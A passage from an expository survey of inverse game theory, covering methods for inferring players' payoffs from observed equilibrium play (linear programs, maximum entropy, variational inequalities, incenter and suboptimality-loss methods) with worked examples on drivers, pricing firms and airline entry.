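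Standard confidence intervals can hide the problem because they treat the estimated rival policies as exact. Liu and Lin propose a confidence set that accounts for errors in those estimates. In simulations with two rivals and 8,000 markets, it contained the true payoffs the intended 95% of the time. Standard intervals for payoffs that depended on the rivals did so only 75% to 78% of the time. With 500 markets, however, the new set also contained the true payoffs less often than intended.

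Liu and Lin then checked how much they could learn from a real data set, American Airlines' decisions about whether to serve routes between large US cities from 2016 to 2019, with Southwest as the rival. The sample has 2,204 route-quarters (one route in one quarter) on 241 routes. The 12 states record the level of demand and whether each airline served the route in the previous quarter. Liu and Lin divided the data into six groups by period and distance so that Southwest's policy would differ between groups.

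With no restriction on how Southwest's presence affects American, there are 48 payoffs to find. The data give only 42 independent equations, but these identify some of the payoffs that depend on Southwest. Even the most precisely estimated of those has a 95% confidence interval 52.7 logit units wide. American's observed behaviour spans 8.9 units, roughly the difference between serving a route 1% and 99% of the time, so the interval allows for almost any effect Southwest could have. Narrowing it to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information.

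However, Southwest served 95.4% of these route-quarters and varied its behaviour little. Liu and Lin grouped the data in five ways, and in three of them the differences in Southwest's policy were no larger than chance would produce. Some of the remaining differences may not be useful either, because fuel cost 36% more in the later period, which probably changed American's own payoffs. The data are even consistent with American ignoring Southwest.

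Studies that treat airline entry as a single decision get narrower answers partly because they leave out the future and assume a simple form for the effect of a rival. An analyst who wants to include the future should check how much the rivals' behaviour varies before estimating any payoffs. If it hardly varies, adding more routes of the same kind will help much less than adding a few where Southwest behaves differently.

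## Finding fitting payoffs by linear programming (from 2011)

Economists usually built their methods for one kind of game, such as an auction or a decision to enter a market. Computer scientists asked whether, for games in general, a computer could take a record of joint play and find payoffs that make that play an equilibrium.

In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by ignoring the mediator's advice. The conditions for this multiply the probability of each joint action by a payoff. Once the analyst has seen how people play, only the payoffs are unknown, so the conditions are linear inequalities. Finding payoffs that satisfy them is a linear program, like Afriat's test, and computers can solve such programs with many thousands of unknowns.

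### A crossing with two drivers

Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing every day, and each can go or wait. Half the time the first driver goes and the second waits, and half the time it is the other way round. Write u(go, wait) for a driver's payoff from going while the other one waits. For each driver, the equilibrium conditions are

½·u(go, wait) ≥ ½·u(wait, wait),

½·u(wait, go) ≥ ½·u(go, go).

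So going against a stopped driver is at least as good as both stopping, and stopping for a moving driver is at least as good as both going. The record contains no other information about what the drivers want. All of these drivers fit it:

| | Go, other waits | Wait, other goes | Both wait | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driver | 3 | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Polite driver | 1 | 3 | 0 | −10 |
| Impatient driver | 3 | 1 | −10 | 0 |

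The impatient driver would rather crash than have both cars stand still. The analyst can't rule this out, because the two drivers never both wait in the record.

A less orderly record would be more informative. Suppose that each driver goes alone in a third of cases, and both wait in the remaining third. A driver told to wait now doesn't know whether the other will go. Waiting is worthwhile only if the driver saves at least as much by not crashing as they would gain by going against a stopped driver. The ordinary driver saves 11 and gives up 3, so they fit the new record, as does the polite driver. The impatient driver saves 1 and gives up 13, so the new record excludes them.

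In *An inverse correlated equilibrium framework for utility learning in multiplayer, noncooperative settings*, Ratliff, Bestick and colleagues (2013) use a linear program of this kind to compute the set of payoff parameters that fit each player, assuming everyone plays a correlated equilibrium.

### Predicting play without choosing a payoff function

Real drivers make mistakes, so there may be no interesting payoffs for which their behaviour is exactly an equilibrium. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, avoid this problem by predicting behaviour directly. They assume that each player's payoff is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and petrol used, and that everyone has the same weights, which the analyst doesn't know.

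For any given weights, the regret of a pattern of play is the most that any player could gain on average from any switch, such as taking the bridge every time they would have taken the tunnel.

The main requirement is that the predicted play must have no more regret than the observed play, whatever the weights are. Suppose that no driver in the record could have saved more than 2 minutes or 0.1 litres of petrol a trip by switching. Then no driver in the predicted traffic may be able to save more than that either, and the same must hold for every combination of the two aims, even for people who enjoy traffic jams. The requirement covers all weights because the analyst doesn't know the drivers' true ones, and any weights for which the prediction had more regret than the record might be theirs.

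There are infinitely many possible weights, but Waugh and colleagues prove the requirement is equivalent to a finite list of linear constraints. Each switch would change a player's features by some average amount. For every switch, the change under the predicted play must be a weighted average of the changes under the observed play.

Many predictions usually satisfy these constraints, and the observed play is always one of them. Waugh and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, which is the most random. Of all the predictions that meet the requirement, it has the smallest error in the worst case, if we measure error by log-loss, which penalises a prediction for giving a low probability to what happens. The resulting probability of a joint action a is proportional to

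exp(−Σ_f λ_f·r_f(a)),

where the sum runs over all switches, r_f(a) lists how switch f would change the player's features, and λ_f is a list of weights. So outcomes that players would gain a lot by changing are improbable.

The formula has a separate list of weights for every switch. A driver considering a switch from the tunnel to the bridge may seem to care mostly about time, while one considering the opposite switch may seem to care mostly about petrol. Waugh and colleagues suggest averaging the lists to get a single estimate of the payoffs, but the prediction doesn't use this average, so the method can predict well even when many different payoffs fit the record.

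### The routing experiment

Waugh and colleagues tested this on a simulated game in which seven drivers choose among four routes home. The features were travel time, distance, petrol, and time spent stopped. The drivers cared mostly about time and a little about petrol, and they played an approximate correlated equilibrium chosen to maximize their total payoff.

The game has 16,384 possible outcomes, so counting how often each one occurs takes a lot of data. The maximum-entropy method needs much less because it uses the data only to estimate 336 averages, one for each pairing of the 84 switches with the four features. It came close to its best performance after 16 observations, and simple counting overtook it only after about 10,000. With few observations, it also did better than a method that inferred each driver's aims separately, ignoring the other drivers.

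In theory, the number of observations needed is at most

(2/ε²)·ln(2SK/δ),

where S is the number of switches, K is the number of features, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and ε is the error in regret as a fraction of roughly the largest regret possible. For an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 5%, this is about 1,900 for seven drivers. Doubling the number of drivers raises it only to about 2,040, although the number of outcomes rises to 268 million.

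The method can also make predictions for a new game with the same features. This requires a further assumption, that weights under which the drivers had little regret in the old game also give them little regret in the new one. Waugh and colleagues tried four changes and compared the results with a logistic model, which predicts outcomes from their features without considering what each driver could have done instead. The log-losses were as follows:

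| Change | Logistic model | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| An eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| A petrol shortage | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Construction on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

Lower is better. Treating all outcomes as equally likely would score about 6.8, and knowing the true probabilities would score about 2.7.

These are good results, but the test suited the method because the simulated drivers' payoffs were weighted sums of the recorded features and their play was close to a correlated equilibrium. In a new game, choosing the most random prediction is also a selection rule, which real players need not follow. Kline and Tamer's approach to changed rules would give a range of predictions instead.

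### Games described by few numbers

The maximum-entropy method generally has to add up a term for every joint action, which takes too long when there are many players. The payoffs can also be too numerous to write down. With 14 drivers and four routes, a full description of one driver's payoffs contains 268 million numbers. But most of these numbers are redundant if a driver cares only about how crowded their own roads are. For a network of ten roads, 140 numbers are then enough, giving the delay on each road for each number of cars from 1 to 14.

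Kuleshov and Schrijvers call games that have such a short description succinct, and show how to infer payoffs in them. Besides traffic, their method covers games on a network, where each player's payoff depends only on their neighbours' actions, and games in which players choose machines to run their jobs. It works as follows:

1. List the outcomes that can matter to a player, such as "being on the bridge with two other cars", and give each one an unknown value. Together these values form the vector v.
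2. Build the outcome matrix O. It has a row for every joint action and a column for every outcome, with a 1 where the joint action produces the outcome and a 0 elsewhere. The player's payoffs are then O·v. A driver whose route uses three roads has three 1s in the row, and the payoff is the sum of three values.
3. For each pair of actions j and k, compute a constraint vector c. For each outcome, it contains the probability that the outcome occurs when the player takes j, minus the probability that it would have occurred if they had taken k instead. The equilibrium condition is that c·v is at least 0.
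4. Require the values in v to add up to 1, so that they can't all be zero.
5. Find any v that satisfies all these conditions, or report that there is none.

The outcome matrix has 268 million rows for 14 drivers, too many for a computer to work with directly. The computer can avoid using the matrix and keep the program small as long as it can calculate the probabilities in the third step without listing every joint action. Kuleshov and Schrijvers check this condition for each kind of game. For a network, the computer multiplies the probabilities of the neighbours' actions. For traffic, it needs the probability that a given number of other drivers use a certain road. The 13 other drivers have 67 million combinations of routes, but the computer can add the drivers one at a time and update the probability of each count, which takes about a hundred small steps for each road.

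The observed behaviour needs a short description as well. A Nash equilibrium always has one, because the players choose independently and the analyst can list each player's probabilities separately. For a correlated equilibrium, Kuleshov and Schrijvers assume that the mediator chooses among a manageable number of plans, such as the two for the orderly drivers at the crossing, and that players randomise independently within each plan.

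### A small congestion game

Suppose three drivers each choose between a northern and a southern road, and all of them independently take the northern one 80% of the time. Write N1, N2 and N3 for the delay on the northern road with one, two or three cars, and S1, S2 and S3 for the southern one. From one driver's point of view, the probabilities are as follows:

| | N1 | N2 | N3 | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
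| If the driver goes north | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| If the driver goes south | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Difference | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 | −0.64 | −0.32 | −0.04 |

The last row is the constraint vector. Delays are costs, so the inequality is reversed, and going north is a best response if the differences multiplied by the delays add up to at most 0. The driver sometimes goes south too, so the sum must also be at least 0. This gives

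0.04·N1 + 0.32·N2 + 0.64·N3 = 0.64·S1 + 0.32·S2 + 0.04·S3.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers allow the analyst to combine records from different games, as long as the values stay the same. Suppose that on some days one driver stays at home, and the other two then go north 95% of the time. This adds the equation

0.05·N1 + 0.95·N2 = 0.95·S1 + 0.05·S2.

With the requirement on the total, there are three equations for six unknowns. Here are two solutions, multiplied by 120 so that they can be read as minutes:

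| | 1 car | 2 cars | 3 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern road, first solution | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Southern road, first solution | 13 | 26 | 39 |
| Northern road, second solution | 33 | 26 | 19 |
| Southern road, second solution | 27 | 14 | 1 |

Other cars slow a driver down in the first solution but speed the driver up in the second, as if people preferred to travel in convoy. A planner minimising total delay should send two cars north and one south in the first case, but all three south in the second.

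The planner could exclude the second solution by requiring that delays never fall as traffic increases. This is another linear condition, so it is easy to add to the program. But a delay of 20 minutes in every case would still fit. Constant delays would fit any behaviour in this game, so the program could never show that the drivers weren't at an equilibrium. It can test for equilibrium only if the analyst rules out such answers or the game doesn't allow them. For example, if the southern route consisted of two roads in a row, constant delays would make it twice as slow, and nobody would take it.

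### Hard to compute, easy to rationalise

Finding a Nash equilibrium from payoffs is much harder than finding payoffs that fit an observed equilibrium, partly because we don't know in advance which actions each player will use. With two players and ten actions each, there are over a million possible combinations of actions in use. Nobody has found an algorithm guaranteed to find an equilibrium in polynomial time, even for two players. An analyst who observes the equilibrium already knows which actions the players use and how often, so they only have to solve the linear program. In Kuleshov and Schrijvers' terms, a Nash equilibrium is hard to compute but easy to rationalise. A correlated equilibrium is easy to compute as well as to rationalise, because the same conditions are also linear in the probabilities when the payoffs are known.

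Kuleshov and Schrijvers mention that Nash equilibria may describe human behaviour badly because they are hard to compute, and people would have to find them somehow. The linear program doesn't answer this objection, since it can find payoffs for which people's behaviour is a Nash equilibrium but doesn't explain how they could have reached it. The positive result also assumes that the analyst knows the game's structure, such as who is whose neighbour. Without this knowledge, the problem is generally intractable.

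### Any fitting answer will do

The program finds one set of payoffs that fits, but any other set that fits would be just as correct. An analyst who sees only the first solution to the congestion game wouldn't know that the second exists. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* therefore gives an algorithm for the diameter of the set of games that fit, which is the largest distance between any two of them. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any single payoff, the diameter in the congestion game is at least 38 minutes, because the two solutions give delays of 39 minutes and 1 minute for three cars on the southern road.

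The paper also covers the case where an observer learns each player's average payoff, for example by timing the drivers' journeys. When all three drivers are on the road, the average journey takes 18.2 minutes in the first solution and 21.8 in the second, so the observer could tell the two solutions apart.

More observations of the same kind are less helpful. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, tested Ratliff and colleagues' linear program on two simulated games in which drivers go or wait. One was an abstract game with two weights per driver, and the other used speeds and distances from a traffic simulator. In both cases the drivers played a correlated equilibrium. The alternative was a maximum-likelihood method, which looks for the payoffs and the equilibrium that together make the observed actions most probable. The average errors in the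 weights were as follows:

| Game and method | 500 observations | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, linear program | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.126 |
| Abstract, maximum likelihood | 0.133 | 0.114 | 0.084 |
| Traffic, linear program | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Traffic, maximum likelihood | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

The true weights in the abstract game were 0.3 and 0.7 for one driver and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other. Guessing 0.5 for every weight would give an error of 0.15, so the linear program did only slightly better. When the simulated drivers had nothing to coordinate their choices, neither method matched their behaviour well.

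Maximum likelihood clearly did better when the drivers were at an equilibrium, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the abstract game, any payoffs that satisfy all the equilibrium conditions for the observed frequencies can also reproduce those frequencies exactly. All such payoffs therefore have the highest possible likelihood, so the method's choice among them must depend on something other than the data.

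## Choosing among fitting payoffs when data are noisy (from 2015)

A linear program chooses arbitrarily among the payoffs that fit, and if the record of play contains errors, there may be no useful payoffs that fit. An analyst with real data therefore needs a way to measure how badly each candidate fits and a rule for choosing among candidates that fit equally well. Quantal response methods provide both by assuming a particular pattern of mistakes. The methods in this section mostly assume no such pattern, and look for payoffs under which the players came as close as possible to best responding. Many are designed for actions that vary continuously, such as prices and quantities.

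### Variational inequalities

Suppose two firms set prices p_1 and p_2, and firm 1 sells 6 − 1.2p_1 + 0.5p_2 units at no cost. Its revenue is p_1 times this number, so when it raises its price slightly, its revenue changes at the rate

6 − 2.4p_1 + 0.5p_2.

If firm 1 can charge whatever it likes, this slope must be zero at its best response. But suppose the law caps prices at 3 and both firms charge 3. The slope is then 0.3, so firm 1 would like to charge more, but 3 is its best legal price. An analyst who assumed a slope of zero would infer the wrong payoffs.

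A variational inequality covers both cases. Let x* list all the players' actions, and let f(x*) list, for each player, minus the slope of their payoff in their own action. Then x* is a Nash equilibrium if and only if

f(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every possible x.

The condition is that no player can gain by moving slightly in any direction open to them. It works if each player's payoff is concave in their own action, because then a player who can't gain from a small move can't gain from a large one either.

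Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013), in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium using Inverse Optimization*, which became a journal article in 2015, turned this condition into a method for inferring payoffs. They allow each observation x_j to miss the condition by some amount ε_j, so that

f(x_j)·(x − x_j) ≥ −ε_j,

and look for the payoffs that make these amounts as small as possible. The condition covers infinitely many alternatives x, but a standard result in optimisation, duality, lets them replace these with a few constraints per observation. If the payoffs are weighted sums of known features and the limits on actions are linear, finding the weights can be a linear program. The analyst never has to compute an equilibrium, so it doesn't matter if the game has several. Other formulas can make the problem much harder. For example, if the firms' demand follows a logit curve, the problem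 is no longer convex, and a computer may get stuck on a poor answer.

The method can also estimate a function without assuming a formula for it. In their traffic example, Bertsimas and colleagues assume that the time needed to drive a road is the time when it is empty, multiplied by an unknown function of how full it is. Many functions would explain the traffic counts about equally well, so they choose the smoothest of these. They also require that the function not fall as traffic increases.

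They prove that payoffs that explain the record well will probably explain new observations too. Suppose the observations are independent, the problem is convex, and the analyst has minimised the largest ε_j. Call this minimum z. With d unknown parameters and N observations, at least a share 1 − q of new observations will satisfy the inequality to within z, with a confidence of at least

1 − Σ C(N, i)·q^i·(1 − q)^(N−i),

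where the sum runs from i = 0 to d, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i observations out of N. To be 95% confident about 95% of new observations, an analyst needs 124 observations for two parameters and 286 for eight.

This guarantee doesn't imply that the payoffs are right, since constant payoffs would satisfy it with z equal to 0. Bertsimas and colleagues exclude constant payoffs with a separate requirement, and they claim only that the fitted model predicts well, not that it reflects reality.

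### Keeping every best-fitting payoff

The numbers for firm 1 come from a simulation in Maddux, Pagan and colleagues (2022), *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games*. In the full version, the firms' sales are as follows:

- Firm 1 sells 1 + ξ − 1.2p_1 + 0.5p_2.
- Firm 2 sells 1 + ξ + 0.3p_1 − p_2.

Here ξ is an economic indicator that the analyst can observe, such as national income. The analyst knows the form of these formulas but not the numbers in them, and sees 50 pairs of equilibrium prices with different values of ξ.

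The data are exact, but they don't identify the payoffs. Both equilibrium prices are proportional to 1 + ξ, so p_2 is always 1.08 times p_1, and the analyst never sees one price change without the other. If firm 1's sales fell by 0.93 for each unit increase in its own price and didn't depend on p_2, it would charge the same prices as before. However many observations the analyst collects, they give only two independent equations for firm 1's four numbers.

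Maddux and colleagues therefore keep all the best-fitting payoffs. For each player, a linear program finds the smallest ε such that no alternative action would have gained the player more than ε in any observation. The method then returns every set of parameters that achieves this minimum. In the simulation, these included the true parameters. The method of Bertsimas and colleagues returned a single set of parameters that explained the prices perfectly but wasn't the true one.

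The same program can handle players who aren't at an equilibrium but keep adjusting. Maddux and colleagues assume that each player's new action is at least as good, or nearly as good, as keeping the old one would have been. They apply this to advertising by Coca-Cola and Pepsi between 1968 and 1986. If M is Coke's share of the market, its next share is

M + k_C·√a_C·(1 − M) − k_P·√a_P·M,

where a_C and a_P are what the two firms spend on advertising. Coke's advertising wins over some of Pepsi's customers, and Pepsi's wins over some of Coke's. The aim is to infer how effective each firm believes the advertising to be, which the numbers k_C and k_P measure. Pepsi's version of the formula also allows for word of mouth. The results were as follows:

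| | k_C (Coke's advertising) | k_P (Pepsi's advertising) | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coke's beliefs | 0.0660 | 0.0569 | 0.0178 |
| Pepsi's beliefs | 0.0357 | 0.0221 | 0.0110 |

The violations are in units of market share, so by its own estimated beliefs, Coke gave up about 1.8 percentage points with its least rational move. Both firms seem to have believed that Coke's advertising worked better. But the estimates depend on how the analyst measures misfit. When Maddux and colleagues minimised a kind of average violation instead of the largest one, Pepsi's k_C fell from 0.0357 to 0.0208. An ordinary regression followed the actual market shares more closely, though it missed their ups and downs. The model also assumes that the firms wanted market share regardless of how much they spent on advertising, so it can't treat a cut in spending as a way to save money.

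### The incenter

If many payoffs fit the data and the analyst needs one, a cautious choice is the one furthest from being ruled out. *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea.

Suppose a driver cares about time and money. One day, given the traffic, she pays a toll of 1 to save ten minutes. Another day she refuses to pay 7 to save ten minutes. On a graph, let the horizontal axis be the weight she puts on ten minutes and the vertical axis the weight she puts on one unit of money. Multiplying both weights by the same number doesn't change her choices, so only the direction from the origin matters. Each choice rules out everything on one side of a line through the origin, which leaves a wedge:

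| Direction | Angle above the horizontal | What ten minutes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Lower edge | 8.1° | 7 |
| Incenter | 26.6° | 2 |
| Upper edge | 45° | 1 |

The incenter is the direction that divides the wedge in half, 18.4° from each edge. Any other direction in the wedge is closer to one of the edges. If an error in the data has moved an edge slightly, the incenter will still fit. With more features, the wedge becomes a cone, and the incenter is the direction with the largest angle to the nearest side.

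However, the incenter depends on the units. If the horizontal axis shows the weight on one minute instead of ten, the edges are at 55.0° and 84.3°. The direction halfway between them gives ten minutes a value of 3.7 instead of 2, although the driver's choices are the same. The analyst should therefore have a reason for choosing those units.

The exact incenter also requires the cone to have some width. When a firm chooses a price strictly between its limits, the result is an equation instead of an inequality, and the cone becomes flat. With noisy data, there may be no cone. When the constraints are too numerous or inconsistent, Cui and colleagues replace them with a loss function, which penalises each candidate for the amount by which it misses every constraint plus a safety margin. Minimising the loss gives an answer even if no payoffs fit perfectly.

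They tested this on 50 simulated pricing games with two firms and 50 Cournot games with three, with 500 observations of each for estimation and another 500 for testing. Their best version also used the knowledge that the game was monotone, a condition on the slopes which, in its strict form, guarantees at most one equilibrium. The average errors were as follows:

| | Incenter, monotone | Best alternative |
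|---|---|---|
| Pricing, error in payoffs | 0.663 | 0.979 |
| Cournot, error in payoffs | 0.562 | 1.089 |
| Cournot, error in predicted output | 1.245 | 3.203 |

The incenter method did better than a random guess, an arbitrary choice among fitting payoffs, and the method of Bertsimas and colleagues, both with and without the extra knowledge, though its lead was smaller without it.

These are large improvements, but the remaining errors are large too. If the lists of parameters were scaled to length 1, an error of 0.663 is an angle of about 39° between the estimate and the truth. The pricing games have a single economic indicator that affects both firms, as in the simulation of Maddux and colleagues, so 500 observations are no more informative about the payoffs than two. The smaller errors must therefore come mostly from how the method chooses among payoffs that fit equally well. The main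 tests also used exact equilibria, so they don't show how well the method handles noise. Cui and colleagues also tested the method on a model of the Sioux Falls road network with 76 roads, but could compare it only with random guessing because the other methods were impractical at that size.

### Minimising the gains from deviating

Another approach is to measure misfit directly by what the players could have gained. The min-max method of Goktas and colleagues looks for the payoffs that solve

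min over payoffs, max over y, of Σ_i [u_i(y_i, x_−i) − u_i(x)].

Here x is the observed play, x_−i is what everyone except player i did, and y_i is an alternative action for player i. For any candidate payoffs, the inner maximum is the sum of the most each player could have gained by deviating alone. It is zero exactly when x is an equilibrium.

The algorithm adjusts the payoffs and the deviations a little at a time. It reaches a sum of at most ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² if payoffs are smooth, each player's payoff is concave in their own action, and each player's regret is convex in the unknown parameters. A refined version needs only about 1/ε steps. The search is manageable because, under these conditions, the payoffs that fit form a convex set, even if the game's equilibria don't. The guarantee for Markov games is much weaker. The number of steps is still polynomial, but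 it grows as 1/ε^10, so halving the error could take about 1,000 times as many steps. If the analyst sees only samples of play and has to find the equilibrium as well, the algorithm is guaranteed only to reach a point where small changes don't help.

To test the method, Goktas and colleagues simulated 500 games of each of several kinds. Some were markets in which the unknown parameters were the buyers' budgets, or their budgets and tastes:

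| Game | Unknown | True parameters found | Remaining gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, linear tastes | Budgets | 100% | 0.0018 |
| Market, linear tastes | Budgets and tastes | 12% | 0.0119 |
| Market, fixed proportions | Budgets | 36.8% | 0.2240 |
| Cournot | Payoff parameters | 95.2% | 0.0000 |
| Price competition | Payoff parameters | 78% | 0.0011 |

In the second row, the players could gain almost nothing by deviating under the inferred payoffs, but those payoffs were usually wrong. With fixed proportions, where buyers want goods only in certain combinations, payoffs aren't smooth, and the algorithm often failed to find a good fit. In the electricity application, the method's predictions had half the mean squared error of ARIMA's.

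Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, average the same sum of gains over many observations and study what happens when the data are noisy. They call this average the suboptimality loss. If payoffs are weighted sums of known features, the loss is convex in the weights. To compute it, the analyst needs only each player's best response to what the others did, which is usually easier to find than an equilibrium.

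The difference from the variational inequality is clearest with one firm. Suppose the firm can produce anything from 0 to 20 and its most profitable output is 10, but a measurement error records its output as 11. If the slope of its profit falls by 1 for each extra unit, the slope at 11 is −1, and moving back to 10 would gain the firm 0.5. The variational inequality instead multiplies the slope by the largest possible move, from 11 to 0, which gives a misfit of 11.

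More generally, let g be the slope of the payoff at the observed action and c its curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. The best response is g/c away, if the limits on actions allow it, and moving there gains g²/(2c). The misfit in the variational inequality depends on g but not directly on c, so an algorithm that minimises it can choose payoffs with hardly any curvature without making the fit worse. Under such payoffs, small changes in circumstances can move the predicted action a long way. Minimising the gain from deviating discourages such payoffs, because reducing c without reducing g makes the gain larger.

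Feik and colleagues relate the two losses to the error in predicting play. Let P be the squared distance from the observed actions to the nearest equilibrium under the inferred payoffs, S the suboptimality loss, and V the loss from the variational inequality. They prove that

(μ − L/2)·P ≤ S ≤ V,

where μ is the least steepness with which the players' combined incentives change, and L limits the curvature of any one player's payoff. If μ is more than half of L, reducing S to zero also reduces the prediction error to zero. Otherwise the result gives no such assurance.

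They tested both methods on a Cournot game with 20 firms selling in seven markets, where each firm could supply only some of the markets. They simulated 50 games with different costs and demand. In each one, they estimated the payoffs from 20 observations with random errors added, then predicted the equilibrium in 50 new situations. With almost no noise, both methods predicted nearly perfectly. When the errors reached about 5% of the size of the equilibrium outputs, the prediction error of the variational inequality method rose sharply, and its estimate of μ dropped towards zero. Feik and colleagues call such estimates degenerate and attribute them to the flattening just described. The error of the suboptimality method grew much more gradually. At a high noise level, more observations helped the suboptimality method but made the variational inequality method worse.

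The advantage depends on each player's payoff being curved in their own action. If the payoff is linear, S and V are equal and the two methods give the same answer. This happens with mixed strategies in an ordinary payoff table, because a player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities. The new loss therefore offers no protection in games like the crossing or the harbour. The experiment also doesn't include the incenter method or any real data, so it doesn't show which method is best in practice.

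### How much data the whole set requires

Barbara and colleagues ask how many observations an analyst needs to estimate the whole set of fitting payoffs. They study two-player games in which each player has n actions, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and strategies stay fixed. They define the error of an estimated set as the largest distance from any payoffs in one set, true or estimated, to the nearest payoffs in the other.

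For exact equilibria, no finite number of observations is always enough, because the payoffs that fit can differ sharply depending on whether an action is never played or only rarely played. In their two-action example, Column's action never varies. Row's payoffs from the two actions, u_1 and u_2, need only satisfy u_2 ≥ u_1 if Row never plays the first action, but must be equal if Row ever does. Payoffs of −1 and 1 fit in the first case, but are a distance of 1 from the nearest payoffs that fit in the second. An analyst who has never seen the first action can't tell which case applies. If Row plays it once in 1,000 rounds on average, the analyst needs about 3,000 rounds for a 95% chance of seeing it, and if Row plays it once in a million, about three million.

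Barbara and colleagues therefore also consider players who use each action either never or with at least some probability π. To get an error below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the analyst then needs a number of observations proportional to at least

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²

in the hardest games. The first term is for seeing every action that the players use, and the second is for measuring the frequencies accurately. A simple procedure achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. It treats the observed frequencies as if they were the true strategies, and returns all payoffs for which they would be an equilibrium.

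Allowing approximate equilibria removes the sudden jump. Suppose Row may lose up to α on average compared with a best response. Playing the first action with probability π costs Row π·(u_2 − u_1), so the payoffs fit only if u_2 − u_1 is at most α/π. If α is 0.01, the limits are as follows:

| How often Row plays the first action | Limit on u_2 − u_1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.5% | 2 |
| 1% | 1 |
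| 2% | 0.5 |

The difference can't exceed 2 anyway, so the first two rows are no restriction, and an action that Row almost never plays no longer matters. But the limit changes quickly between 0.5% and 2%, so the analyst has to measure small frequencies precisely. The number of observations needed in the hardest games is now proportional to at least

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²·α),

and the same simple procedure achieves this when ε is small. Reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes about 100 times as much data. A cruder argument would have suggested 10,000 times as much, but the frequencies of rare actions vary less from sample to sample, which makes them easier to measure.

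Players at an exact equilibrium also satisfy any positive tolerance. An analyst who worries about rare actions can therefore choose a small α and estimate the larger set, which still contains the true payoffs. These results cover only sampling errors. They assume the analyst records every action correctly, so they don't apply to mismeasured outputs like those in the Cournot experiment.

### One answer or the whole set

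A single set of fitting payoffs may be enough to predict play under familiar conditions. In the pricing simulation, all the payoffs that fit the 50 observations predict the same prices for any new value of ξ. Feik and colleagues judge their method mainly by its predictions.

The choice of payoffs matters more when the rules change. Suppose that ξ is 5, so firm 1 charges about 3.2, and a regulator then caps firm 2's price at 2. With the true payoffs, firm 1 would lower its price to 2.9. But firm 1 wouldn't change its price if its customers ignored firm 2, and would lower it to nearly 1.9 if they were extremely sensitive to firm 2's price. All three predictions come from payoffs that fit the record perfectly, but a method that returns a single set of payoffs would give only one of them.

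The full set of fitting payoffs can be too complicated to use directly, since a game with two players and ten actions each has 200 payoffs. As a compromise, Bertsimas and colleagues suggest reporting the range of one quantity at a time. The analyst allows slightly more misfit than the minimum, then finds the lowest and highest values of, say, the travel time on a road at a given level of traffic. Finding each value is an optimisation problem of the same manageable kind as before. Predictions that require solving for a new equilibrium are harder to bound, and the analyst still has to decide how much extra misfit to allow. Reporting ranges seems a sensible default when a decision depends on one or two predictions, because it shows whether the choice among fitting payoffs affects them.

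When the range is too wide to be useful, collecting a different kind of observation may help more than changing the method. If a cap on firm 2's price had applied in just one of the 50 observations, the analyst would have seen firm 1 respond to a rival's price that had changed on its own. With exact data, this would have supplied the missing equation and narrowed the range to a single number.

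## Inferring who the players are and whom they affect (from 2015)

Most of the methods so far start with a list of players and some knowledge of whose actions matter to whom. This information is easy to get for an auction, but in a parliament or a group of friends it may be what the analyst most wants to find out.

### Payoffs and graph together

The linear program of Kuleshov and Schrijvers finds payoffs quickly if the analyst knows the graph, which links each player to the others who affect their payoff. They also consider an analyst who watches the same players in several games, where the payoffs stay the same but the graph may differ. The analyst has a list of candidate graphs for each game, and must choose one from each list and find payoffs that make the observed play in every game an equilibrium. With three candidates for each of 40 games, there are about 12 billion billion combinations,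 too many to try one by one.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that this problem is NP-hard. A fast method that always solved it would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Their proof translates one of these, a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, into an inverse game. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the task is to make every clause true by declaring each variable true or false. The translation works as follows:

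1. Create a player for each variable, with the actions "true" and "false", and one extra player, the hub, who has only one action.
2. Create a game for each clause. In the game for "x or y or not z", players x and y play "true" and player z plays "false". The hub has a link to exactly one of these three, but the analyst doesn't know which.
3. Players whose variables aren't in the clause have no link. Let each of them play "true" in one such game and "false" in the others. Both actions must then be best responses for a player without a link, so such a player is indifferent.
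4. Require every player to care about their action in some situation. Each player must then strictly prefer one action when they have a link to the hub.

If x has the link in the game above, x must prefer "true", and so can't have the link in any game where x plays "false". Choosing the graphs therefore means picking one true statement from each clause without contradiction, which solves the puzzle.

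This is a worst-case result, and its proof relies on the graph changing from game to game. If all the games had the same graph and there were only a few candidates for it, the analyst could run the linear program once for each candidate.

### Influence in the Senate

Honorio and Ortiz (2012), in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, which became a journal article in 2015, infer a graph from nothing but people's votes. They use a model that Irfan and Ortiz had introduced to find the most influential senators. Each player votes yes (+1) or no (−1), and player i's payoff is

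x_i·(Σ_j w_ij·x_j − b_i),

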